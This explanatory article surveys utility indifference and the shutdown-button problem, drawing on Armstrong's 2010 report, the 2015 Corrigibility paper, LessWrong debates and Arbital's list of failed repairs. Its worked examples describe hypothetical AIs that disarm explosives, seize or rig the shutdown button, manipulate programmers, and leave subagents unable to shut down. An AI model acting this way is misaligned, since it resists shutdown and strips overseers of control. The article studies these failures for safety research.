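# Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference proposal and the shutdown-button problem

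## The detonator scenario and the 2010 proposal

Utility indifference is a method for adjusting an artificial agent's goals so that it has no preference about whether a chosen event happens. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in *Utility indifference* (2010), a five-page technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, as a way to stop a powerful AI from interfering with a device meant to destroy it. Researchers now call the underlying difficulty the shutdown problem. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. It is part of the wider subject of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its makers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. According to the *Utility indifference* page on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment, Armstrong's was the first technical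 proposal for any part of corrigibility.

In Armstrong's scenario, the makers of an AI do not fully know its motives. They hope it will cooperate with humanity, but in case it does not, they rig it with explosives and put someone at the detonator, ready to press it at the first hint that the AI is "defecting", meaning something like trying to take over. The AI can know about the explosives too, so if it decides to defect, it will take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it does anything suspicious. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for an AI much cleverer than people.

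The AI would behave this way even if it had no fear of death. Armstrong assumes that it has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it ranks actions by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. An action with a one-in-four chance of an outcome worth 8, and otherwise an outcome worth 0, has an expected utility of 2. A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken only over outcomes in which some condition holds. Given that the outcome worth 8 occurs, the expected utility of that action is 8. Now take an AI whose utility function rewards paperclips, one of Arbital's examples. It will make fewer paperclips if the explosives go off, so any plan that prevents this scores higher, and the AI disarms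 them. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason to disarm them.

The AI would have nothing to gain by disarming the explosives if its makers set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of successful defection, but to do this they would have to know the utility of defection. Armstrong points out that if they knew it, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and have no need of explosives. The problem only arises when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow and "defection" is too complicated for them to define.

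### The construction

Armstrong avoids this by placing a random event X, the gate event, between the detonator and the explosives, and making the AI indifferent to that event alone. When the detonator is triggered, the explosives go off if X = 1, which has probability p, and nothing happens if X = 0, which has probability 1 − p. The makers choose p very close to 1, so triggering the detonator almost always sets off the explosives.

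In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) restated the scenario with an off button in place of the explosives. The button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event acts as the gate, either letting the signal pass or blocking it. The makers have to define only that event for the AI, not what a button is or what counts as a person pressing one.

The adjusted utility function, v, comes from the original one, u, in four steps.

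1. Separate the possible worlds in which X happens at all from those in which it never does (because nobody pressed the button, say, or because the AI cut the wire first). In worlds where X never happens, v = u.
2. Sort the remaining worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E everything is identical until the gate: the same plans, the same person, the same press. Each group then splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0.
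3. For each group, work out U(E₁) and U(E₀), the expected utilities under u given that the world lies in E₁ or in E₀.
4. In E₀, leave v = u. In E₁, set v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The amount added in the last step, −U(E₁) + U(E₀), is the correction term. Because it is the same for every world in E₁, the average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), or U(E₀). This is also the average of v over E₀, so the two outcomes of the gate now have equal expected utility. The makers did not need to know what u rewards, since the formula only shifts the utilities in E₁ until their average matches the average in E₀.

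Armstrong's first version did not sort worlds by shared history. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong, he describes starting with a single correction for all the X = 1 worlds, until the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. Two have X = 0 and are worth 2 and 0, and two have X = 1 and are both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world, and the AI is indifferent. If it then learns something that rules out one world from each pair, leaving the X = 0 world worth 2 and an X = 1 world worth 1, it prefers X = 0 and has a reason to interfere. Sorting by shared history prevents this because evidence that arrives before X cannot distinguish between worlds that are identical up to X, so the AI rules out or keeps each group as a whole.

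Armstrong uses that observation to prove the report's main result, Theorem 2.3: an agent that maximises v is indifferent to the value of p until X. Before the gate operates, the agent makes the same decisions whether p is 1% or 99.99%. So the makers can raise p as close to 1 as they like without giving the AI any new reason to tamper.

### A worked example

Suppose that under u a successful takeover is worth 10 and destruction is worth 0. Disarming the explosives first costs 1, in effort or added risk. The gate detonates 99% of the time, and the person at the button will certainly press it if the AI defects with the explosives still live. An AI that maximises u compares two ways of defecting:

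- leave the explosives alone: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- disarm them first: 10 − 1 = 9

It disarms them, and would do so for any gate that detonated more than one time in ten.

Under v, the worlds where the AI leaves the explosives alone and the person presses the button form one group, with U(E₁) = 0 and U(E₀) = 10. The correction term is therefore 10, and the world in which the explosives destroy the AI now counts as 10. If the AI disarms the explosives, X never happens and v = u. So the comparison becomes:

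- leave the explosives alone: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10
- disarm them first: 9

The AI leaves them alone, and 99 times in 100 they destroy it.

The effect depends on disarming lowering the AI's expected utility. If it did not, the two plans would tie at 10 and v would not favor either. Even a small reduction is enough, as in the LessWrong version, where the AI has a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons if it ignores the human observer and a 2% chance if it also has to control the observer.

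Indifference makes the explosives more likely to work, but it also removes them as a deterrent. Suppose honest cooperation is worth 9.5 to the AI. Under u, the best form of defection is worth 9, so the AI cooperates. Under v, defection is worth 10, so it defects. Armstrong accepted this in a later LessWrong thread, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, where he said that the explosives would then serve only as security for the human race. If the makers also wanted a threat, he suggested, they could add a second batch of explosives to which the AI was not indifferent, kept as separate from the first as possible. The AI would still have good reason to try to disable the second batch, but the first would remain as a backup.

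### What the method requires

Armstrong gave the gate some chance of blocking the signal because the correction term contains U(E₀), an average over worlds in which the gate does block it. If the AI worked out beforehand that this could not happen, those worlds would have a total probability of zero, and the average would become zero divided by zero. Armstrong worried that the AI's calculations might then break down, so he wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement. An AI with good enough physics might predict an ordinary coin toss before it lands, but nobody can predict a quantum measurement that way, and its probabilities stay fixed. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment. In 2015 he allowed that the chance of blocking could be zero, but thought this might interfere with the AI's reasoning about what would happen if things went differently.

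The method also requires that the makers be able to find the utility function u and either change or check it, though they need not understand it. Someone has to sort the possible worlds into groups as well. Armstrong doubted that humans could do this and thought the AI would be much better at it, but he called handing over the job potentially dangerous, since the AI would keep revising both itself and its picture of the world.

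A lemma in the report shows that an AI that cannot yet tell two groups apart may apply one correction to both, because p is the same for every group and X does not depend on anything earlier. If the AI later learns to distinguish them, it can refine the correction without making its earlier calculations wrong. The makers can also use the lemma to run a test with a crude, readable approximation of the AI's utility function. They can pick any set of histories leading up to X and check that the two outcomes of the gate come out equal.

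Armstrong was more worried about self-improvement, because an AI that can rewrite itself may replace its utility function if it expects a new one to serve its current goals better. He treats the adjustment as a filter F, so that v = F(u), and notes that applying the filter a second time changes nothing. He writes that it "feels evident" that an AI with a filtered utility function will only swap it for another filtered one, unless it has some outside reason to drop the filter, such as another agent who has sworn to blow up every AI that carries it. But he adds that this is not automatically true. The AI might also keep the filter and defeat its purpose, for instance by raising the value of defection in worlds where X never happens, which the filter does not affect. The report ends by advising great care. That seems right to me, because Armstrong proves the indifference theorem but supports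 the claim that indifference survives self-modification only with an intuition.

Even with the filter intact, the AI has no reason to look after the button. According to Armstrong's 2015 paper, the AI will not press the button or try to prevent a press, but it may dismantle the apparatus if it needs the raw materials. He concludes that the AI's makers must combine indifference with more active measures. Arbital's stricter requirements for a solution include keeping the switch in working order.

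### The objections on LessWrong

Readers of the LessWrong post first challenged the assumption of access to the utility function. The commenter RolfAndreassen objected that the filter is fine if you know which part of the code contains the utility function and can be sure it will stay there, but that anyone who could calculate the utility of outcomes as a separate module would hardly need the AI, since they could feed in their own possible actions and pick the best one. In a real AI, the calculation would more likely be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal steps, with no obvious place to attach a filter. A blunter version of the objection in the discussion was that filtering the utility function is unnecessary if you know it and impossible if you don't.

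Armstrong replied that knowing what a utility function is and knowing whether it leads to outcomes you like are completely different things. Someone, or some simple subroutine, has to know enough about u to apply the filter, and the filter is far simpler than u is likely to be. This resolves the dilemma, because a person can know the full text of a rule without knowing what it will lead to. It is a much weaker answer to RolfAndreassen's point, because a simple filter does not help if no separate u exists anywhere in the system.

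Another commenter proposed getting the same result by changing the AI's beliefs instead of its utility function u. Every world with X = 1 would get a starting probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities would be scaled up to sum to one. In the worked example, an AI that was certain the gate would block the signal would value leaving the explosives alone at 10 and disarming them at 9, exactly as under v. Armstrong agreed that the behaviour would be the same. An agent with v has accurate beliefs about the event but behaves exactly as if it thought the event impossible, which is called effective disbelief. A later theorem states the equivalence formally.

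Armstrong still preferred to change the AI's utilities rather than its beliefs. An AI with doctored beliefs might deduce that humans had doctored them, and why. It would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might act to change its own starting probabilities. If it survived an event it had considered impossible, nobody could predict what it would conclude. Armstrong noted in 2015 that the direction of the adjustment also matters. If he had reset the X = 0 worlds to match the X = 1 worlds, the AI would behave as if shutdown always worked.

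The commenter then used the equivalence to attack the detonator scenario. An AI that acts as if the explosives will never go off would still avoid alarming the person in the room, who might telephone the power plant or have another button that the AI does not know about. It would look fully cooperative until it had gathered enough power to survive every other countermeasure, and by then the explosives might make little difference. Armstrong replied on LessWrong that they would make little difference, but maybe some, since the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first and so give people time to react. In the later thread he described the detonator as "effectively just an inert lump" from the AI's perspective, low on its list of things to seize.

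Effective disbelief can cause problems even when the button works. A participant in that later thread pointed out that an AI which plans as if shutdown will never come could start running aircraft or nuclear plants moments before someone shuts it down, which might make the button too dangerous to press. Armstrong did not dispute this. He said the proposal was nothing like a complete solution and expected people to use it in subtler ways than with explosives.

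He intended the method for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions but could word its answers to manipulate whoever reads them. Suppose its answers pass through a channel with a tiny chance of erasing them, and the makers set its utility in the worlds where someone reads an answer to match its utility in the worlds where the channel erases it. The oracle then acts as if nobody will ever read its answers, so it has nothing to gain from manipulation. The method suits this case better than the explosives because acting as if nobody will read the answers is itself the safeguard.

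In another long exchange on the 2010 post, a commenter said that if someone made them indifferent to dying, they would buy a lottery ticket and commit to suicide if it lost. Suppose that not playing is worth 0, and that a ticket has a 1% chance of bringing 99 and otherwise brings −1, so that playing is also worth 0 on average. Once the commenter has made the commitment, they survive only if the ticket wins, so surviving is worth 99. If indifference sets the value of dying equal to the average value of surviving, then dying is also worth 99, and the plan is worth 99 whether or not the ticket wins. An AI that reasoned like this would gamble wildly and arrange its own destruction after every loss.

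Armstrong answered that dying after a loss is worth only as much as surviving that loss would have been. The commenter replied with a more careful version. They would build an agent to play the lottery at 11pm and try to kill them if it lost. They would then shut their eyes and ears until midnight, when they would learn whether anyone had tried to kill them. Because they would observe nothing before midnight, they could not distinguish the histories in which the agent won from those in which it lost. All these histories would fall into one group, and the agent would have won in nearly all of the ones the commenter survived.

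The reply depended on the definition of X. In the report, X is a particular quantum event inside a particular detonator, and the hired agent can only set the detonator off. The gate is then either 1 or 0, but the ticket has already lost in both cases, because the two outcomes share their history up to X. So U(E₀) is −1, the value of having lost and survived, and the correction term gives the same value to having lost and died. Worlds in which the ticket won never reach the gate, and the filter does not change them. The plan is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × (−1) = 0, no better than staying at home.

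The commenter conceded, and traced part of the confusion to the post, which grouped worlds by what the AI could observe before X, whereas the report groups them by their actual history. Armstrong could think of only two remaining ways to break the indifference. Someone might find a way to manipulate the probabilities of quantum events, or might offer the AI a reward for ceasing to be indifferent. Ordinary bribes fail because a reward promised for X = 0 raises U(E₀), which counts equally whether X is 0 or 1, and the correction term subtracts any reward promised for X = 1.

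All of this depends on no plan being able to influence the outcome of the gate X. A scheme that balanced "someone pressed the button" against "nobody pressed the button" would lack this protection, because an AI may well be able to arrange for the button to be pressed after bad luck and left alone after good luck.

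## Two versions of the shutdown button in 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a scheme of this kind, which balances a pressed button against an unpressed one. Armstrong co-wrote the paper with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote it for a workshop in Austin, Texas, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it on 18 October 2014, three months before the workshop.

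In their definition, a corrigible agent must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates has to be corrigible too.

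Soares and colleagues rejected the obvious way to get this behaviour, which is to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving people, blocking the button and so on. An agent that still stands to gain from misleading its programmers will look for ways of doing so that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to run such a search, even if you expect it to fail. They wanted an agent that never has the incentive to mislead. They used the shutdown button as a small, formal case in which to look for one, and did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents.

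### Three steps and five requirements

In their model the agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and one observation tells the agent whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown one, U_S, rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single U that meets five requirements:

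1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents (programs or machines that act on their own) and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. If the reward is 0, the agent expects 5. If blocking the press lowers U_N by 1, the agent will block it and get 9. If the reward is 20, the agent expects 15. If forcing a press also lowers U_N by 1, the agent will force it and get the full 20, because U_N no longer counts once the press is certain. An agent that wants a press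 but cannot reach the button is especially dangerous, because it might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general: the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent a press if the reward is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough. In the example, the agent gains by blocking a press whenever the reward is below 8 and by forcing one whenever it is above 10. A reward between 8 and 10 is safe only because blocking greatly reduces the agent's utility. If blocking reduced it by 0.1, the lower limit would rise to 9.8. As the loss from manipulation approaches zero, the safe range narrows to 10, exactly what the agent could get without a press.

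Even a perfectly chosen reward goes out of date when the agent learns something new, a flaw that Bostrom found in Armstrong's first version. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanatory post, illustrates this with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a coin hidden under a cloth shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, and a red box holds $50. You get the blue box unless someone presses a button, in which case you get the red one. You have no reason to care about the button until the cloth comes off. Then you want to press it if the coin shows tails and keep everyone else away from it if the coin shows heads.

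### The correction term

The reward therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Adapting Armstrong's idea, Soares and colleagues set U = U_N if there is no press and U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is one, where the correction term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Each E is a conditional expectation for an agent that has taken the first action a₁. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, which removes its reason to cause one. When the agent chooses its second action, a₁ is already fixed, so f(a₁) is a constant and cannot affect the choice. After a press, the agent therefore maximises U_S and shuts down, which meets the first requirement.

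The main result takes two lines:

- if there is no press, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a₁]
- if there is a press, it is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which is also E[U_N | no press; a₁]

Because the two expected utilities are equal, the probability of a press drops out. Until it observes the button, the agent maximises E[U_N | no press; a₁], exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press. This is the same effective disbelief as before, but without a gate. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10. Blocking a press or making one more likely lowers this by 1 to 9, so the agent does neither.

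### Heavy machinery

The fourth requirement fails completely. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to write the software for heavy machinery at the start of a construction project. The agent could program the machines to halt safely when someone presses the button, but that takes some extra time or computing power, and the agent plans as if no one will ever press it.

Suppose careful software gives a U_N of 10 and, after a press, a U_S of 0. Careless software saves a little effort, so its U_N is 10.01, but after a press the machines keep running and U_S is −1,000. The correction term for the careless software is 10.01 + 1,000, which cancels the loss and brings the agent's total after a press to −1,000 + 1,010.01 = 10.01. The total for the careful software is 10, so the agent prefers the careless software. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent will accept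 an arbitrarily large loss of U_S for any gain in U_N, however small.

The same goes for preparing for shutdown. In *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an AI that coordinates drones around the world would give up nothing beforehand to make sure they could land safely after the button was pressed. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that a naive form of indifference also fails to preserve shutdown in the subagents of systems that learn their goals from people.

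This failure follows from the fifth requirement, at least as Soares and colleagues formalised it. A pure U_N maximiser would not use resources to keep its subagents obedient, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed will not either. Presumably it should use some, but Soares and colleagues could not say how much. An agent that had to preserve its ability to shut down above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it still could. U_S is also hard to write. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

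### The coin and the arm

In the second failure, the agent manipulates the button. Suppose the agent observes the result of a fair coin toss as well as the state of the button, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, heads and tails are equally likely when the button isn't pressed, so it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

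The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the correction term raises the agent's total to the 10 it would have had with heads. The agent is "managing the news" by tying the press to bad luck, so that only good luck remains among the cases it counts. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them.

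This is consistent with the result that the agent will not give up utility to change the probability of a press, because that result only covers actions that lower E[U_N | no press; a₁], and the arm raises it. The agent would build the arm even if doing so used up 4 units of utility. The casino game looks similar, but its problem is that the $50 stays fixed, which the casino could solve by recalculating the amount once the cloth is off. With the arm, the agent exploits the recalculated amount.

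The agent would also remove an existing arm that pressed the button on heads. Soares and colleagues were more worried about cases where people do what the arm did. If the programmers tend to press the button when something happens that the agent regards as very good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. If it cannot reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that somebody shuts it down. They thought that replacing conditional expectations with some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and left the details to future work.

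### Armstrong's method for changing goals

Armstrong's own paper for the same workshop contains a mechanism that does much of this. The paper is about agents that learn their values as they act and may try to influence what they learn. In Armstrong's example, an agent is evenly split between thinking it should bake cakes and thinking it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which is right. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, but if it stays split and causes three deaths, it will score half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

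To remove this incentive, Armstrong adapted indifference to a change of goals. The agent begins with a utility function u, and a signal tells it to change to v. In the 2010 report v was an adjusted form of u, but here it can be any goal at all. For a shutdown button, u is U_N and v is U_S. The signal passes through a gate like the one in 2010, except that a block is now permanent. If the change goes through, the agent maximises v and also receives a fixed compensation:

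E(u | change blocked) − E(v | change made).

Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure u maximiser before the change and a pure v maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility. One of his lemmas shows that, before the change, the agent plans as if u were permanent. If it can raise u by 5 now or by 6 later, it waits, even when it knows that it will have switched to v by then, and so it never raises u by either amount.

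Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later formalised the idea and applied it to a robot at a concert venue. The robot's job is to give wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, then move to the bar and serve people with wristbands. If its makers add a reward for checking ages to a reward for serving drinks, the robot gives everyone a wristband. That earns it 0.99 per person on average, against about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. If the robot instead switches from the first reward to the second and is compensated at the switch, the compensation cancels whatever the extra wristbands would earn at the bar, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

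### The exchange with Jessica Taylor

Armstrong's compensation looks almost identical to f(a₁), but the first term is different. His later note *Indifference utility functions* writes that term in full as E(u | press, change blocked), where Soares and colleagues have E[U_N | no press]. Armstrong's version makes the arm useless, for the same reason that the lottery plan failed against the 2010 design. If the gate blocked the change, the coin would still show tails, so tails counts as 0 and heads as 10, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

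The researcher Jessica Taylor doubted that Armstrong's method escaped the problem, and tested it with an example in the comments on his post *Double indifference is better indifference*. An AI that wants paperclips builds a subagent and goes to sleep. The subagent draws from 1 to 10 units of resources, with each amount equally likely, and can make one paperclip per unit. It can also press a button that changes the original AI's goal from paperclips to staples. It can make 42 staples however many units it draws. A subagent that never presses the button scores 5.5 on average.

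Taylor's alternative is a subagent that presses the button whenever it draws 1 to 5. It makes an average of 8 paperclips when it does not press. When it does press, it makes 42 staples, and the compensation subtracts 42 for the staples and adds an amount for the lost paperclips. The score depends on that amount:

- if it is the average with no press, the plan scores ½ × 8 + ½ × (42 − 42 + 8) = 8
- if it is the average after a press that the gate blocks, the plan scores ½ × 8 + ½ × (42 − 42 + 3) = 5.5

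Taylor had used the first calculation. Armstrong replied that he meant the second, and blamed his sloppy definitions for the confusion. The draws of 1 to 5 still average 3 when the gate blocks the press, so the subagent gains nothing by having the button pressed on those draws. Taylor agreed that this avoided the problem, and explained that the gate supplies a causal counterfactual. The agent considers what would happen if something from outside blocked the change and left everything before it as it was. Conditioning on "no press" instead selects the cases in which nobody pressed the button, and the agent can arrange for those to be the lucky ones.

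### People who press and fail

The gate creates its own problem, because the agent plans as if the button does not work. A commenter in the same exchange pointed out that the agent would bet at any odds that its goals will never change.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post from May 2016, describes a worse consequence, which it credits to Yudkowsky. If people press the button and nothing happens, they will probably try to stop the AI some other way, perhaps with bombs. The worlds where the button fails are the ones the AI cares about, so it has a reason to act beforehand to prevent people from resisting after a failed press, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. The makers could promise not to use bombs if the button failed, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic.

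Armstrong later conceded the point. He had wanted to compare a world in which people press the button with one in which they choose not to, but his method compares the first world with one in which they press the button and it fails. People may behave very differently after a failed press, so the AI's estimate of u can be very different too. Both versions therefore have a problem with the comparison they use. An agent that compares a press with no press can manage the news, and one that compares a press with a failed press has to prepare for people who have just found out that their button is broken.

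*Double indifference is better indifference* was about another weakness. The compensation depends on the AI's own estimates, so an AI that expects its goals to change can gain by skewing those estimates. It can raise its estimate of what u would be if the gate blocked the change, and lower its estimate of what v would be if the change went through.

### Whether the gate makes subagents obey

The two workshop papers disagree about subagents, although Armstrong is an author of both. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version averts the heavy-machinery failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles. Armstrong's own paper lists the failure as an open issue. He writes that the agent might have no motive to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or might create subagents without it. He thought a small tweak might resolve this but did not supply one.

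Armstrong's own paper is right, as the heavy-machinery example shows. Before the change, his agent maximises E(u | change blocked), which is 10 with careful software and 10.01 with careless software. U_S appears once as the new goal and once, with a minus sign, in the compensation, so the two cancel in expectation and the −1,000 disappears as it did before. The gate changes what the agent compares a press with, but gives it no reason to care what happens after one. The joint paper's claim is not true of the method Armstrong published, though it may describe an earlier draft, since the joint paper cites his as forthcoming under a slightly different title. Armstrong says the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and he calls this a feature of the setup because indifference requires it. *Learning values versus indifference* draws the same conclusion about learning,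 that an indifferent AI has no incentive to manipulate or preserve the process that teaches it values.

The compensation is also unprotected. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new goal, which would make the compensation more stable and probably leave the agent's behaviour the same. A similar change would help with the machinery. If the agent kept even a thousandth of its stake in U_S, it would lose 1 and gain only 0.01 by writing careless software, so it would write careful software. But it would then no longer be exactly indifferent to the button. It would have a slight reason to cause a press if it expected U_S to be above zero afterwards, or to prevent one if it expected U_S to be below zero.

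## The Arbital page and the search for repairs, 2015 to 2018

By 2016 researchers had tried several ways of repairing the idea, and Eliezer Yudkowsky listed them on Arbital's *Utility indifference* page with the reason each one failed. Longterm Wiki's copy, *Utility Indifference (Armstrong 2010, edited by Yudkowsky)*, lists him as editor and dates the last update to 14 July 2016. Arbital, a would-be successor to Wikipedia, closed in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes how the LessWrong team and MIRI later moved its public pages to LessWrong.

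### The switch problem

Yudkowsky's "switch problem" is to combine U_N and U_S so that an AI changes from one to the other when someone presses a button. The AI must want to keep the button and the switching mechanism working, even if it can rewrite its own code, but it must not want to cause or prevent a press. He assumes that someone has already written a satisfactory U_S.

The first condition rules out simply adding a routine that suspends the AI after a press. If the rest of the code still searches for ways to make paperclips, and the AI understands that the routine will reduce the number of paperclips it makes, the search will favor deleting the routine, possibly in secret. Yudkowsky calls such code reflectively inconsistent, meaning it would rewrite itself if it could. The makers have to change the goal itself, so that an AI without a shutdown routine would want to write one.

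He thought a solution would be useful beyond off switches. An AI that learns its values from people needs goals that depend on what it observes, which can give it a reason to tamper with the observations. A button is about the simplest case, since the AI only has to observe whether someone has pressed it.

### The offset θ

The first attempt on the page uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Like a fixed shutdown reward, it fails because the makers cannot foresee the AI's best plans well enough to make the two functions equally attractive.

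The second attempt, "naive indifference", adds an offset θ to U_S after a press:

θ = max E[U_N | a] − max E[U_S | a]

Each maximum is the highest expected utility that any available action a can achieve. After a press, an AI that maximizes expected U_S therefore gets max E[U_S | a] + θ, which equals the best it could have achieved under U_N.

Yudkowsky attributes the objection to himself and Fallenstein. The AI's prospects change over time, so it matters when the AI calculates θ. Suppose that on Monday its best plan is worth 10 under U_N and 6 under U_S, so θ is 4. On Tuesday, bad news cuts the 10 to 3. With Monday's θ, a press is still worth 10, so the AI prefers one. Recalculating gives θ = −3, which makes a press worth 3, the same as no press. But on Monday the AI would not approve of later using a different θ, so it has a reason to prevent the recalculation.

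The makers could instead build the recalculation into the utility function from the start. The AI would then agree with its later selves, but anything that lowered its expected utility under U_S would raise θ by the same amount. It would therefore act as if U_N were its whole utility function, as in the heavy-machinery case, and would lose nothing by deleting its shutdown routine.

### How far the objection reaches the 2010 report

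Yudkowsky presents θ, the difference between the best attainable values of two utility functions, as the solution in Armstrong's 2010 report. But Armstrong uses only one function there, u, and adjusts it by the difference between its averages over the two outcomes of a random event. His offset is much closer to the correction terms of 2015.

Part of the objection still applies, because the 2010 correction term contains −U(E₁), which cancels any loss or gain that the AI causes in the worlds where the explosives go off. This does less harm than in the switch problem, because the makers only want the AI destroyed after the signal, so there is no U_S for it to neglect.

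Yudkowsky's conclusion that the AI would readily discard the safety mechanism does not apply directly to the report's formula, which differs from the one he refutes. In the worked example with the detonator, leaving the explosives alone is worth 10 under v and disarming them is worth 9. If the AI replaced v with u, its later self would disarm them. That would lose 1 under v, so the AI has a reason to keep v. The smaller the loss from disarming, the weaker this reason is, and the AI still has no reason to maintain the explosives. Yudkowsky's verdict that the report posed the problem without solving it is still fair.

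### The asteroid and the button

The third attempt drops the offset and gives the two functions fixed weights:

0.75 × E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, press]

The AI behaves as if the chance of a press were always 25%, so it gains nothing by changing the real chance. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Under U_N a miss is worth 100 and a hit 0, while U_S is the same either way. If the AI leaves the button alone, the first term is 0.75 × (0.01 × 100) = 0.75. If it seizes the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid hits, then the asteroid misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and the first term is 0.75 × 100 = 75.

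The AI acts as if this commitment cut the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%, although the asteroid is as likely to hit as before. It would also buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, as if that gave it a 75% chance of winning. The AI is managing the news, as with the coin and the arm, even though there is no correction term here.

### Stable actions

Jessica Taylor and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah considered using the real probability of a press instead of a fixed 25%. In the simpler, evidential form of their rule, the AI looks for an action a₀ and a probability q that meet two conditions:

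- a₀ maximises (1 − q) × E[U_N | a, no press] + q × E[U_S | a, press]
- q is the real probability of a press if the AI takes a₀

The AI holds q fixed while it compares actions, but the action it chooses has to make q correct.

Yudkowsky argues that this rule has no stable answer in the asteroid case. His numbers work if a hit is equally bad under both utility functions. Suppose both assign 100 to a miss and 0 to a hit. Pressing the button only if the asteroid hits then scores 100 × (1 − q), and pressing it only if the asteroid misses scores 100 × q.

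| Assumed q | Press on a hit | Press on a miss | Real chance of a press under the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The last row sends the AI back to 0.99, and it alternates between the two plans forever.

If a hit lowers only U_N, however, pressing on a miss adds nothing to the score. Pressing on a hit is then better even at q = 0.99. That is also the real probability of a press under that plan, so the rule has a stable answer. With these two plans, the answer is stable only if a hit lowers U_S by less than about 1/99 as much as it lowers U_N. It is also a bad answer, because the AI still seizes the button and ties it to the asteroid.

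Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaces "given no press" with do(no press). This is the same kind of causal counterfactual that Armstrong's gate supplies, written in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under do(no press), the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting whether or not the AI has tied the button to it, so the AI gains nothing from the trick. Yudkowsky suspected that an AI reasoning this way might assign little or no probability to the actual world, because it could no longer account for real correlations between the button and other things.

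*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* illustrates the suspicion with a three-sided die. If the die lands on one very unlikely side, a hidden mechanism holds the button up. If it lands on another, equally unlikely side, a mechanism pushes the button down. On the third side, the button works normally. The AI counts U_N only in the first case and U_S only in the second. Pushing the button has no effect in either case, so the AI has no reason to press it or guard it.

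This version also handles the heavy machinery example, because U_S no longer cancels. With equal weights, careful software scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while careless software scores ½ × 10.01 − ½ × 1,000, or about −495.

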